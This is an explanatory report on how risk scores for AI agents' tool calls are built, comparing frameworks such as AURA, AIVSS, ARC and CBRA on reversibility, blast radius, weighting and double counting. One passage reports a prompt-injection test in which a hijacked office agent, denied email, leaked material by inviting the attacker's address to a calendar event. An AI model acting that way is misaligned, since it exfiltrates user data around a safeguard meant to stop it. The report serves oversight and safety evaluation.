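# Risk dimensions for the actions of AI agents: which are used, how they are weighted, and whether the weights transfer

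## What a risk score for an agent's action consists of

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are software functions that let it read files, run code, send messages or change records. Because agents can do real damage with these tools, companies and researchers have begun to grade the risk of their actions. They usually score an action on several aspects of risk, such as how hard its effects are to undo and how many people it affects, and combine the scores into one number. That number helps to decide whether the action goes ahead, waits for a person to review it or is blocked.

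There is no settled definition of an agent. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, acknowledges this in version 0.8 of AIVSS, its scoring system for agent vulnerabilities, and uses a working definition that includes setting goals, planning and using memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more narrowly, as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions. The narrower definition suits measurement because each use of a tool leaves a record that someone can count and grade.

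An action is one step that an agent takes through a tool. Programmers call this a tool call. The model names a tool and supplies the details, and ordinary software carries out the request. What counts as one action depends on how a developer divided up the tools. An agent that writes to 500 customers may make 500 calls or a single call to a mailing-list tool, and a score per action will differ between the two cases.

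Four actions serve as running examples. An agent at an online shop reads a customer record, edits a version-controlled file (one whose earlier versions a developer can restore), emails a customer, and runs a migration on a production database (a script that restructures or rewrites the live data the business depends on). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rates the irreversibility of such steps from 0 to 1: 0.00 for reading, 0.10 for writing to a version-controlled file, 0.80 for sending an email, and, in one worked case, 0.90 for a production migration.

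People score actions mainly because they cannot review them all. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls from outside customers on a scale of 1 to 10. The vast majority scored low, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Someone approving every call would spend most of the day on steps that hardly matter. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), a risk framework for agents, therefore suggests sample cut-offs on a scale of 0 to 100: automatic approval up to 30, some safeguard between 30 and 60, and a human decision above 60. In its example, a web agent is about to submit a sign-up form containing someone's personal details. The action scores 58, so the agent first confirms which email address to use and verifies the user.

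A risk score need not be the sole basis for permitting an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the score only for actions that fixed rules already allow, to decide whether they need an extra approval or more logging. If a company's rules forbid sending personal data to an outside address without explicit approval, for example, a low score should not override them.

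For insurers, Xu and colleagues estimate the likely cost of claims from a stretch of agent work and use it to calculate a premium. Testers and auditors score actions after the fact. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, regraded tests in which planted instructions try to hijack an office agent. By the usual yes-or-no count, a defence that removed dangerous tools had cut successful attacks from 40% to zero. Grading the agent's actions revealed an episode that the count had missed. The agent couldn't send email, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and passed the material along that way.

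### The parts of a score

Suppose the online shop judges its agent's actions on three dimensions, or aspects of an action: reversibility (how far, at what cost and how soon people can undo the effects), blast radius (how many people, records or systems the action can affect) and data sensitivity. The shop scores each action on each dimension from 0 (no concern) to 10 (the worst case). Each dimension also has a weight, a number that sets how much its score counts in the total. All the figures in the table are invented.

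| Action | Reversibility (weight 0.5) | Blast radius (weight 0.3) | Data sensitivity (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Edit a version-controlled file | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Email a customer | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Run a migration on a production database | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.3 |

The last column comes from a combination rule, the formula or procedure that turns several scores into one score, tier or decision. The shop uses a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. For the email, that gives 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8. Thresholds then determine what happens to each action based on its total. For example, actions below 3 might go ahead, those from 3 up to 7 might go ahead after an automatic check, and those at 7 or above might wait for a person. Under these thresholds, the agent may read the record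 and edit the file freely, the email gets an automatic check, and the migration waits for a person.

Context means the circumstances of an action that change its risk. The same migration script might score 1 on every dimension if it ran on a test database of made-up customers. Its total would then drop from 8.3 to 1.0 and it would run unattended, even though the command was identical. Satta Chiris and Mishra therefore assign each score to a pair of an action and a context.

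A dimension is worth scoring separately if it can vary independently of the others. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test framework for agents that is distinct from AURA, uses leaked credentials as an example. Sending the same credentials to a thousand people instead of one changes the scale of the message but not its intrinsic harm. If two dimensions always rose and fell together, scoring both would mostly count one concern twice.

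Each part of the shop's scheme is a choice that can change the decision about an action. Swapping the weights of reversibility and data sensitivity raises the score for reading a customer record from 1.9 to 4.3, over the first threshold, although the action itself is the same. If the shop instead used the highest single score, without weights, reading the record would score 8 and wait for a person, along with the email and the migration. The weighted sum lets two low scores offset the 8 for data sensitivity, a property known as compensation.

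Some schemes use no weights. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system for intercepting tool calls, labels its test scenarios by a short procedure. The risk is at least high if nobody can undo the effect without outside help, such as a backup. A wider reach raises the risk by one level, and so does any contact with passwords or keys. High and critical risks lead to a block. Taken literally, the procedure blocks an ordinary email to a customer, because nobody can unsend it, so a company whose agent routinely emails customers could not use the procedure unchanged.

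### Where the method comes from

Risk scoring is much older than AI agents. It began with multiplying likelihood by severity, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million counts as an expected loss of $10,000. Xu and colleagues still do this in their worked migration case, where a 0.221 probability of failure and $29,200 at stake give an expected loss of $6,453. Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military wrote down as a procedure in 1949, extends the idea to cases without a dollar figure. Engineers commonly list the ways each part of a machine can fail, rate every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detecting it in time, and multiply the three ratings into a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000. A drawback of multiplying is that very different failures can get the same score. A failure with severity 9 and other ratings of 2 and 2 gets 36,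 as does one with severity 3 and other ratings of 4 and 3.

The closer precedent is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst picks a category for each of several properties, such as what access an attacker needs and how badly the flaw exposes data, and a fixed function turns the categories into a number. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns the method, explains in its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, that the Base properties describe the flaw itself, while Threat and Environmental properties adjust the result for known attacks and for an organisation's own circumstances. If nobody fills these in, the calculation assumes the worst case. The US National Vulnerability Database, or NVD, lists the official bands for the current version: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. The *CVSS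 v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the Base score measures severity, not risk. The shop's invented total has the same limit, since its three dimensions describe how bad a mistake would be, not how likely the agent is to make one.

### What the number is attached to

Published frameworks score at least five different things: a single action, a whole agent system, a flaw inside an agent, an add-on skill, and a full sequence of actions. Many of the scores look alike, so it is easy to mistakenly compare ones that measure different things.

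Even scores for single actions can run in opposite directions. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents GuardedAct, a system for agents that repair failing servers. It scores each repair by how confidently operators could reverse it, so higher scores are better, and repairs that score 0.6 or more run automatically. On AURA's sample scale, a human takes over at 60 out of 100. Scores also depend on their purpose. Xu and colleagues give every read action a zero, whatever it reads, because they are pricing insurance claims and assume that reading alone cannot produce one. In Anthropic's ratings, fetching medical records for users averaged 4.4, above the 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications. Neither rating is a mistake, because Claude was judging potential harm in general, which includes harm to a patient whose records reach the wrong person, even if no insurer pays.

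A score for a whole agent covers what it could do across every task it might be given. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent on twelve dimensions and places it in one of three tiers, each with its own set of controls. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes a similar review of proposed uses, without numbers, that covers factors such as what untrusted content the agent takes in and on whose behalf it acts. An agent's tier can differ sharply from the risk of its typical action. ARC's illustrative profiles put a decision-support system that mostly gives advice in the highest tier because it works with regulated data, and a purchasing agent that spends money in the middle tier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) starts from the actions and gets a different order. In its ranking by actions alone, a fully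 autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, though sensitive data can then raise the reading agent's risk.

AIVSS scores a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. It takes the flaw's CVSS score as a floor and adds to it according to what the agent around the flaw can do. OWASP's example is a flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a database. The flaw is serious in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP calls it catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor by itself. Because the score describes the flaw in its setting, it stays the same whether the agent is reading a record or running a migration. OWASP also tells users not to average AIVSS scores across findings, so an average that mixes them with tiers from ARC or totals from AURA is unlikely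 to be meaningful.

Skills are packages that people install to extend an agent. According to *SkillTester* (2026), they may bundle instructions, scripts, setup steps and outside references, and they change both what the agent can do and whom it trusts. In *SkillVetBench*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) have a language model read a skill without running it and score it from 0 to 10. Their hypothetical inbox-cleaning skill, which searches a mailbox and deletes what it finds, scores 7.2, or "high". A CVSS score of 7.2 is also "high", because the two scales share the same cut-offs, but the language model's score measures how dangerous the skill is when an agent uses it, while CVSS measures how exploitable and damaging it is as code. The language model judged skills in the data-exposure category suspicious, but they averaged only 1.84 on CVSS, which cannot express the danger in their plain-language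 instructions. Hossain and colleagues report the two scores separately for this reason.

A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action is harmless on its own. For example, reading one customer's record and emailing another customer are both routine, but if the email contains the record, the agent has leaked personal data. Anthropic acknowledges that its study of isolated tool calls does not capture how actions build up in this way. Owiredu-Ashley grades the whole run on seven levels, from L0 for no harmful effect to L6. The worst single action determines the grade except at L6, which applies only when an agent completes two or more harmful actions of rising severity, such as copying data out and then deleting the original.

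Xu and colleagues score both the individual steps and the whole sequence on a scale of 0 to 1, and the two scores can differ widely. In their migration case, the agent takes ten steps, most of them reads. The migration itself scores 0.621, and the average step scores 0.070. The whole sequence scores 0.290 under a rule that combines the average with the worst steps. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore stop the migration if applied to individual actions, but allow it if applied to the whole sequence.

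## Which dimensions recur across the published frameworks

Autonomy, reversibility and blast radius are the most common dimensions in published risk frameworks for AI agents, though none is a separate dimension in every framework. The dimensions fall into three groups. The first describes the effects of an action, such as whether anyone can undo it. The second describes the agent and its supervision, such as which tools the agent has and whether a person approves its steps. The third consists of governance principles, such as fairness and transparency, that come from general guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

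The table below compares eight frameworks, including five already introduced: AURA, AIVSS, ARC, the skill score in SkillVetBench and the insurance method of Xu and colleagues. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) scores agents at financial institutions on the harm a wrong output could do, their degree of autonomy and their tools. *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rates AI systems on criticality, autonomy, access permissions and "impact radius". IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, tells organisations to consider an agent's autonomy and the scope and reversibility of its actions. Conventus Law's summary of this guidance, *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also lists sensitive data, links to external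 systems and the complexity of the task.

"Yes" means the framework lists the dimension as its own item. "Partly" means the framework covers it through another item or in a separate step. AURA's row combines its core list with its sign-up form example, with "cascading impact" counted as blast radius and "privacy" as data sensitivity.

| Framework | Effect: reversibility | Effect: blast radius | Effect: data sensitivity | Agent: autonomy | Agent: tools and permissions | Agent: memory | Agent: links to other agents or skills | Governance principles |
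|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA, Satta Chiris and Mishra, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| CBRA, Cloud Security Alliance, November 2025 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| AIVSS 0.8, OWASP, March 2026 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Singapore's framework, IMDA, May 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
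| SkillVetBench, Hossain and colleagues, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Insurance method, Xu and colleagues, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Recursive Governance, Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| ARC, Liu and colleagues, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Autonomy is a separate dimension in six of the eight frameworks, reversibility in five, and blast radius in five. The lists are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, Liu and colleagues cite both AURA and CBRA as earlier work.

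Many of the missing dimensions can be explained by what a framework scores. Hossain and colleagues judge a skill without knowing how closely its user will supervise the agent, so autonomy would be hard to rate. Xu and colleagues insure only agents in a defined role with limited permissions, so permissions differ little among the cases they compare.

The omission of reversibility from AIVSS is harder to justify. Its ten factors all describe the agent: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and self-modification. AIVSS accounts for the effects of an attack only through the CVSS score, which measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability but not whether anyone can repair it. A flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files could therefore score the same with or without backups,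 unless the assessor treats the backups as a mitigation, which can lower the total by up to a third.

Focusing on the agent does help people choose a remedy. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that scores only 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS because of the agent around it. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, since patching the flaw alone will barely reduce the risk.

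In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj treat reversibility only as a property of tools. Each tool that can make irreversible changes adds 5 points to an agent's tool score, and each read-only tool for internal data adds 0.5. The score is capped at 20, and many harmless tools can outscore a few dangerous ones. Among the 17 invented agents in the paper's simulation, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools gets 20 points, while an agent that executes trades gets 13. The indexer still falls in the lowest risk tier because its impact and autonomy are low. Narayanan and Nagaraj also use "blast radius" in their own sense, to mean the set of agents that depend on a failed agent.

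Few of the lists cover how likely an agent is to make a mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance asks about the worst case instead, reasoning that threats change while the possible damage stays much the same. The closest substitutes are uncertainty in the insurance method, unpredictability in AIVSS and, in SkillVetBench, how easily a user's text can redirect a skill. Singapore's "complexity of the task" may also indicate this likelihood, since agents are presumably more likely to fail at complex tasks.

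Government security agencies group the risks differently. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) groups them under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released the guidance jointly with the Australian centre and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These headings describe sources of risk, so a company could not easily score a single email on them. Privilege comes closest to a dimension in the table. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* quotes the guidance's statement that agents' privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

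### AURA's survey of governance frameworks

AURA is the only one of the eight frameworks that makes governance principles its core dimensions. Satta Chiris and Mishra chose these dimensions by surveying 11 AI governance frameworks that they describe as prominent. These include the EU AI Act, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, a Council of Europe treaty, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and a set of ethical principles by the philosophers Floridi and Cowls. They listed the dimensions each framework covers and counted how often each one recurred. They report accountability in all 11, transparency and fairness in 10, and privacy and human oversight in 9.

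They took this overlap as a sign of growing international consensus about what an assessment must cover, and call the resulting dimensions "ground-truth". Users can add dimensions for their field, such as a sector's regulations, and for the particular action. A developer can fix these additions in advance or have a language model propose them while the agent runs. In a sample split, the ground-truth dimensions get 50% of the weight, the field dimensions 40% and the action dimensions 10%.

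The paper includes a table of the 11 frameworks and their dimensions, so a reader can repeat the count. Most of the reported figures are too high.

| Principle | Reported | Count by name | Count on a looser reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability or governance | 11 | 6 | 9, with auditing and traceability |
| Transparency or explicability | 10 | 6 | 10, with explainability and traceability |
| Fairness, bias or non-discrimination | 10 | 8 | 9, with "inclusion" |
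| Privacy | 9 | 4 | 6, with data governance and data integrity |
| Human oversight of AI | 9 | 2 | 5, with any mention of oversight or autonomy |

Only the count for transparency reaches its reported figure, and only on the looser reading. The original documents contain far more than the table rows, so checking them in full might raise the other counts.

Even correct counts would not show that these principles matter most for judging an action, because most of the surveyed frameworks are about how organisations should govern AI or how good a model is. An online shop has the same accountability arrangements whether its agent is reading a customer record or running a migration, so an accountability score adds the same amount to both totals. Including that score can still distort the decision. If the shop gave half the weight to such principles and rated itself 2 out of 10 on them for every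 action, the migration's total would fall from 8.3 to 5.15, and the migration would no longer wait for a person.

AURA's worked example leaves out most of the core list. Satta Chiris and Mishra score an agent that is about to submit a sign-up form on consent, autonomy, reversibility, cascading impact and privacy. Privacy is on the core list and autonomy is related to human oversight, but accountability, transparency and fairness are not scored. Consent (0.80 out of 1), autonomy (0.72) and reversibility (0.55) score highest, yet reversibility appears in none of the survey's 11 rows. If reversibility counted as specific to the action under the sample split, it could add at most 10 points out of 100, not enough alone to prevent automatic approval.

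Liu and colleagues also derived ARC's dimensions from governance frameworks, three of which are in AURA's survey too: the EU AI Act, the US framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Yet their twelve dimensions include neither fairness nor transparency. Evidently the source documents did not determine the choice of dimensions, and both teams relied on their own judgement about what matters for agents.

Governance principles can still be useful as risk dimensions when they vary from one action to the next. Fairness is irrelevant to most file edits but central when an agent screens job applicants, a use that the Cloud Security Alliance places in its medium tier partly because of possible discrimination. IMDA similarly holds that transparency, accountability and fairness still apply to agents but need translating into practice. AIVSS does this for transparency with an opacity factor, which is 0 if logs allow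 full tracing of the agent's decisions and 1 if nobody can work out why it acted. The insurance method has a dimension for how clearly a loss traces back to the agent, which is a narrow form of accountability. If a principle does not vary between actions, a company can check it once, when it approves the agent.

### Overlap and double counting

Longer lists are more likely to include two dimensions that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the online shop adds "privacy" to its three dimensions, gives it the same weight as data sensitivity and scores every action identically on both. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the two dimensions together make up a third of the total, whereas data sensitivity alone made up a fifth. The score for reading a customer record rises from 1.9 to 2.9. Another near-copy, perhaps called "confidentiality", would raise it to 3.6 and trigger an automatic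 check, although nobody at the shop decided that sensitive data should matter more.

Dimensions can overlap by definition. CBRA defines impact radius as the greatest plausible harm from one failure "given the permissions and autonomy you granted", then multiplies it by separate scores for permissions and autonomy. Its high-risk example, an agent that can change access rules in production, scores 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permissions and 3 for impact. The product is 54, though the Cloud Security Alliance prints 48. Cutting the permissions score to 2 lowers the product to 36. But narrower permissions should also shrink the impact radius, and if that score falls to 2 as well, the same change counts twice and the product drops to 24.

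*Recursive Governance* has a similar problem. Its top impact rating describes an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. Tools and autonomy are scored separately, so the same facts raise all three scores. Impact and autonomy have a correlation of 0.92 across the paper's 17 agents. Those agents are invented, so this isn't evidence about real banks, but it does suggest that the two scores would seldom disagree.

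Dimensions with distinct definitions can also overlap when they are rated. Hossain and colleagues call the five dimensions in SkillVetBench "orthogonal", meaning independent, but also report that the scores rise together across malicious skills. In five of the seven categories of malicious skill, the average ratings on two dimensions are identical to two decimal places: how easily text can redirect a skill, and how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others. The language model that did the rating may hardly have distinguished these two dimensions, although averages can hide differences between individual skills. Hossain and colleagues did try to avoid a different overlap by giving data sensitivity and irreversibility less weight, because both tend to rise with CVSS.

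Overlap between dimensions does more harm under some combination rules than others. ARC scores the scope of an agent's decisions separately from its blast radius, although "enterprise-wide" describes the top level of both. A single top score puts an agent in ARC's highest tier, so a second one doesn't change the tier, but in a weighted sum it would raise the total.

Merging two concerns into one dimension can make some agents hard to classify. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, criticises a four-step scale from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that runs from read-only agents with fixed workflows to fully autonomous ones. The scale has no clear place for an agent that monitors payments on its own initiative but cannot change anything. Huang proposes rating what an agent may do to data separately from how independently it works. IMDA makes much the same distinction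 between an agent's "action-space" and its autonomy.

Separating data access from independence still leaves open how much each should count. For example, Huang's article describes a self-directed, read-only fraud detector as inherently less risky than an agent that can write data but needs approval for each change. Yet Huang's formula, which multiplies a rating for data access by one for independence, gives the fraud detector a 3 and the other agent a 2.

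### How to tell whether a list is complete

A list of dimensions is incomplete if two actions get the same score on every dimension but an informed person would treat them differently. The online shop's list is incomplete in this way. Suppose its agent emails a customer's record to that customer, and then emails the same record to a stranger. Both emails score 5.8 because nobody can unsend either one, each reaches one person, and both contain the same data, but only the second is a leak. ARC's dimension for the paths by which data can leave would draw attention to the danger, but it describes the routes available to the agent, not the recipient of a particular email.

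Some frameworks acknowledge gaps in their lists of dimensions. Liu and colleagues supplement ARC's twelve dimensions with a checklist of factors that may not fit them, including financial transactions and real-time decisions. These factors affect which safeguards ARC recommends but not the agent's tier. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added system complexity and the use of third-party products to its risk factors.

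A tougher test is whether the dimensions would have flagged each loss in a large set of real incidents in advance. Xu and colleagues ran a related check using 10,037 records from VCDB, a public database of security incidents that is not specific to AI agents. However, they were auditing their coverage of the ways in which losses arise, not their list of risk dimensions.

One statistical test is to remove each dimension in turn and see how much the results change. Xu and colleagues found that removing irreversibility cut a rank correlation (a measure of how well two orderings agree) from 0.948 to 0.751, while removing blast radius or uncertainty cut it less. This is some evidence that irreversibility adds information of its own, but their formula multiplies the other dimensions by it, so removing it was bound to have a large effect.

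Removing dimensions from a score can show which are redundant, but finding missing ones requires comparing the score with a method that uses more of the record. On 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, the five-dimension score of Xu and colleagues reached 0.637 in predicting failure, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A simple model using only which tools the agent had used reached 0.658, and a neural network using the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676. The five dimensions, or the formula that combined them, therefore left out some useful information in the records. Part of the gap may be due to training, since the two other models learned from the data while the five-dimension score had only two adjustable numbers. Failing at a coding task also differs from causing harm, so a list of dimensions that predicted failure perfectly could still omit something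 that matters, such as who receives an email.

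## Dimensions that describe what an action does

Five dimensions describe an action's effects, regardless of which agent takes it: reversibility, blast radius, data sensitivity, external visibility and timing. Reversibility is the hardest to score, because "undo" can mean several things and published scales differ even on how reversible sending an email is.

### Reversibility

The reversibility of an action can be broken down into four questions. Can anyone restore the file, database or account to its earlier state? Can anyone undo what followed from the change, such as a customer's purchase prompted by a mistaken email? What would the repair cost, and how long would it take? Will somebody notice the mistake while repair is still possible?

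*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring the state alone. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of past values may supply the record, but it doesn't give an agent permission to restore those values.

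Undoing an agent's action by restoring the exact earlier state can erase work that other people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, but a person had to decide when the agent and the colleague had changed the same line. Similarly, removing a database table that the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state but also destroyed a row that somebody had added in the meantime.

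Even when nobody can undo an action, a later one may make up for it, as a refund does for a mistaken charge. This is compensation in the ordinary sense, not the property of combination rules of the same name. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate ordinary software screens, treats a mistaken notification as "compensatable" because the agent can send a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi instead class any deliberate message to outsiders as irreversible, since deleting it later doesn't make the reader forget it. Each view fits some emails. A correction repairs most of the harm from a wrong delivery date, but none of the harm from revealing another customer's home address to a violent ex-partner.

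Four hard cases show how the answers to the four questions come apart.

| Case | Restoring the state | Undoing the consequences | Cost of repair | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent to a customer | Impossible in the customer's mailbox | A correction helps, unless the email revealed a secret or the customer has acted on it | Small for a correction, large if the shop must honour a mistaken offer | None, unless the mail system holds messages back for a while |
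| Password posted on a public page | Possible for the page, not for copies | A new password makes the old one useless but does not reverse what an intruder has done | Updating every system that uses the password | Until an intruder finds it |
| Payment that the shop can have refunded | The balance returns, though both transactions stay on record | Usually possible, unless the missing money made another payment fail | Fees and staff time | Until the refund period ends |
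| Deletion with a backup | Possible up to the last backup | Sales lost during the outage stay lost | Perhaps hours of work | Until the backup expires |

Whether a leak can be remedied depends on what was leaked. The shop can replace a leaked password but not a customer's medical diagnosis. Whether a payment can be reversed depends largely on who controls the refund. The shop can easily recover the money if it can trigger the refund itself at a known cost, but the money may be gone if a stranger has to agree to return it. Reversing a deletion similarly depends on access, because the agent cannot directly use a backup that only a database administrator can open.

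Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes: *no effect*, *restorable*, *compensable* (a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost), *hard to recover* (repair needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort) and *irreversible*. ARC, the framework of Liu and colleagues, has three levels: fully reversible, partially reversible, and irreversible or cascading. SkillVetBench, by Hossain and colleagues, has four: read-only (0), "reversible" (1), "difficult" (2) and irreversible (3). The insurance rubric of Xu and colleagues assigns numbers from 0 to 1. In the table below, the insurance values are the published ones, while the ARC levels and Waghmare and Sufi's classes are interpretations of their definitions. ARC is designed to rate whole agents, so applying it to single actions goes beyond its intended use.

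| Action | Insurance value | ARC level | Waghmare and Sufi's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or search | 0.00 | Fully reversible | No effect |
| Write to a version-controlled file | 0.10 | Fully reversible | Restorable |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 | Partially reversible | Restorable or hard to recover, depending on who can restore |
| Send an email or other external message | 0.80 | Irreversible or cascading | Irreversible |
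| Commit a payment | 0.90 | Partially reversible with a refund, otherwise irreversible | Compensable with a refund at known cost, otherwise worse |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 | Irreversible or cascading | Irreversible |

ARC's levels are quick to apply but coarse, because sending an email and permanently deleting a customer database are both rated at the top level. The top level also combines two different properties, cascading effects and irreversibility. A price change, for example, may cascade into several other systems and still be easy to reverse.

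The insurance values separate more cases, but they have no unit. A value of 0.80 for an email doesn't mean that 80% of the harm is permanent, or that 80% of mistaken emails are beyond repair. Some categories also overlap. The rubric gives 0.25 to an "idempotent" request to another program, meaning one that has no further effect if repeated, and 0.55 to a request that isn't idempotent. A request to permanently delete an account is idempotent but can't be undone, so it could score 0.25 under one heading and 1.00 under another.

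Xu and colleagues tell users to override these defaults when backups, transaction logs or approval steps change how reversible an action is. A backup clearly justifies an override if it exists when the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi let a company lower an action's class if it saves the earlier state and confirms the save before each call. If the save fails, the original class applies. A saved copy of one file does not justify a lower class for payments, changes to other files or anything that outsiders have seen. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under simulated conditions, 15 of 59 additions to files qualified for a lower class.

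An approval step lets a manager reject a bad payment, but it doesn't make a wrongly approved payment easier to get back. It should lower the irreversibility value only if it keeps the action cancellable, such as by leaving a payment pending overnight. Otherwise the approval belongs under supervision, and a company that also scores supervision would count the approval twice if it lowered the irreversibility value too.

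The production migration that Xu and colleagues score 0.90 overwrote live records without a trial run. A database's undo command can reverse such a mistake only until the database commits the change, which makes it permanent. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, one tool committed every update before it returned, so the undo command could not reverse them. The testers could still restore the records because they had saved the old values themselves.

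Scoring a tool by its name can hide large differences in what it does. Even closing a browser tab may destroy an unsaved draft. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. It did not restore drafts in a richer text editor in any of the three browsers.

Reversibility is also distinct from severity. A thank-you email is irreversible but harmless, while an outage that staff can end in an hour may cause serious losses on the busiest shopping day of the year.

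### Formal measures of irreversibility and side effects

Researchers in automated planning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) studied irreversibility before language models used tools. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an action in classical planning is reversible if some sequence of later actions can restore the state before it. This yes-or-no test does not measure how long that sequence is or how much an irreversible action destroys.

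Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues made it a matter of degree in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). They compare the state after an action with the state that would have followed from doing nothing. For every possible state x, they take the drop in how easily the agent can reach x, and average the drops:

loss = (1/N) × Σ max(R(idle, x) − R(acted, x), 0)

N is the number of possible states. R is 1 if the agent is already in state x, is multiplied by a fixed factor below 1 for each step the agent would need to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it. Suppose a customer record can be live, archived or deleted, the factor is 0.9, and an agent can archive or delete a live record in one step. Deleting the record permanently gives a loss of 0.63. The loss falls to 0.41 if the agent can restore the record in ten steps, and to 0.06 if it can do so in one.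 The loss therefore depends on both whether the action can be undone and how many steps that takes.

The comparison with doing nothing matters because, if the agent compared every later state with the starting state, other people's changes would count against it and it would have a reason to prevent them.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), replaced states with goals. Besides its real task, their agent has a set of auxiliary goals, and it pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them:

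penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after each choice. Taking the absolute value penalizes gaining ability as much as losing it. An agent at the online shop would be penalized both for deleting the customer database and for obtaining an administrator's password. In small grid-world games, randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent many side effects.

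Follow-up work tried to make these ideas practical. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) reduced side effects in SafeLife, a much larger game, by using a single random auxiliary goal. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) rewarded the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimated reversibility from experience by training a network to predict which of two observations comes first, since events that always occur in one order are probably hard to reverse.

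None of these measures is easy to compute for a real tool call. Relative reachability requires a list of possible states and a model of how actions lead from one to another, and nobody has either for a company's databases, its staff and its customers' mailboxes. Attainable utility doesn't need the list, but someone still has to choose the auxiliary goals and estimate how well the agent could pursue each one after the call. Both measures need an estimate of what would have happened without the action. After an email is sent, much of the relevant state is what the customer now knows, which no software can read or reset.

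POLAR avoids this problem by having a human curator record, for each tool in a field such as airline bookings, whether another tool reverses it exactly, reverses it under a stated condition, or compensates for it at some loss. Tools that permanently consume something or affect the outside world score zero. Before a call, the software searches these records for steps that would undo it, scores them by the weakest step, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. Blocking raised the average task score for four of six models on airline tasks but lowered it for five of the six on retail tasks, where it probably stopped many calls that the customer wanted. Kang and colleagues note that task scores do not measure prevented harm. The records also do not guarantee that an undo will work. POLAR therefore still depends on a judgement about reversibility, but makes that judgement easier to inspect.

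### Blast radius

ARC rates blast radius in levels from a single user or small scope, through a team or department, to the whole enterprise or the public. Hossain and colleagues give a score of 0 if harm stays with the user who made the request, 1 for a bounded group, 2 for everyone on a platform and 3 for external systems or third parties. Xu and colleagues estimate the number of affected items on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 records to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10.

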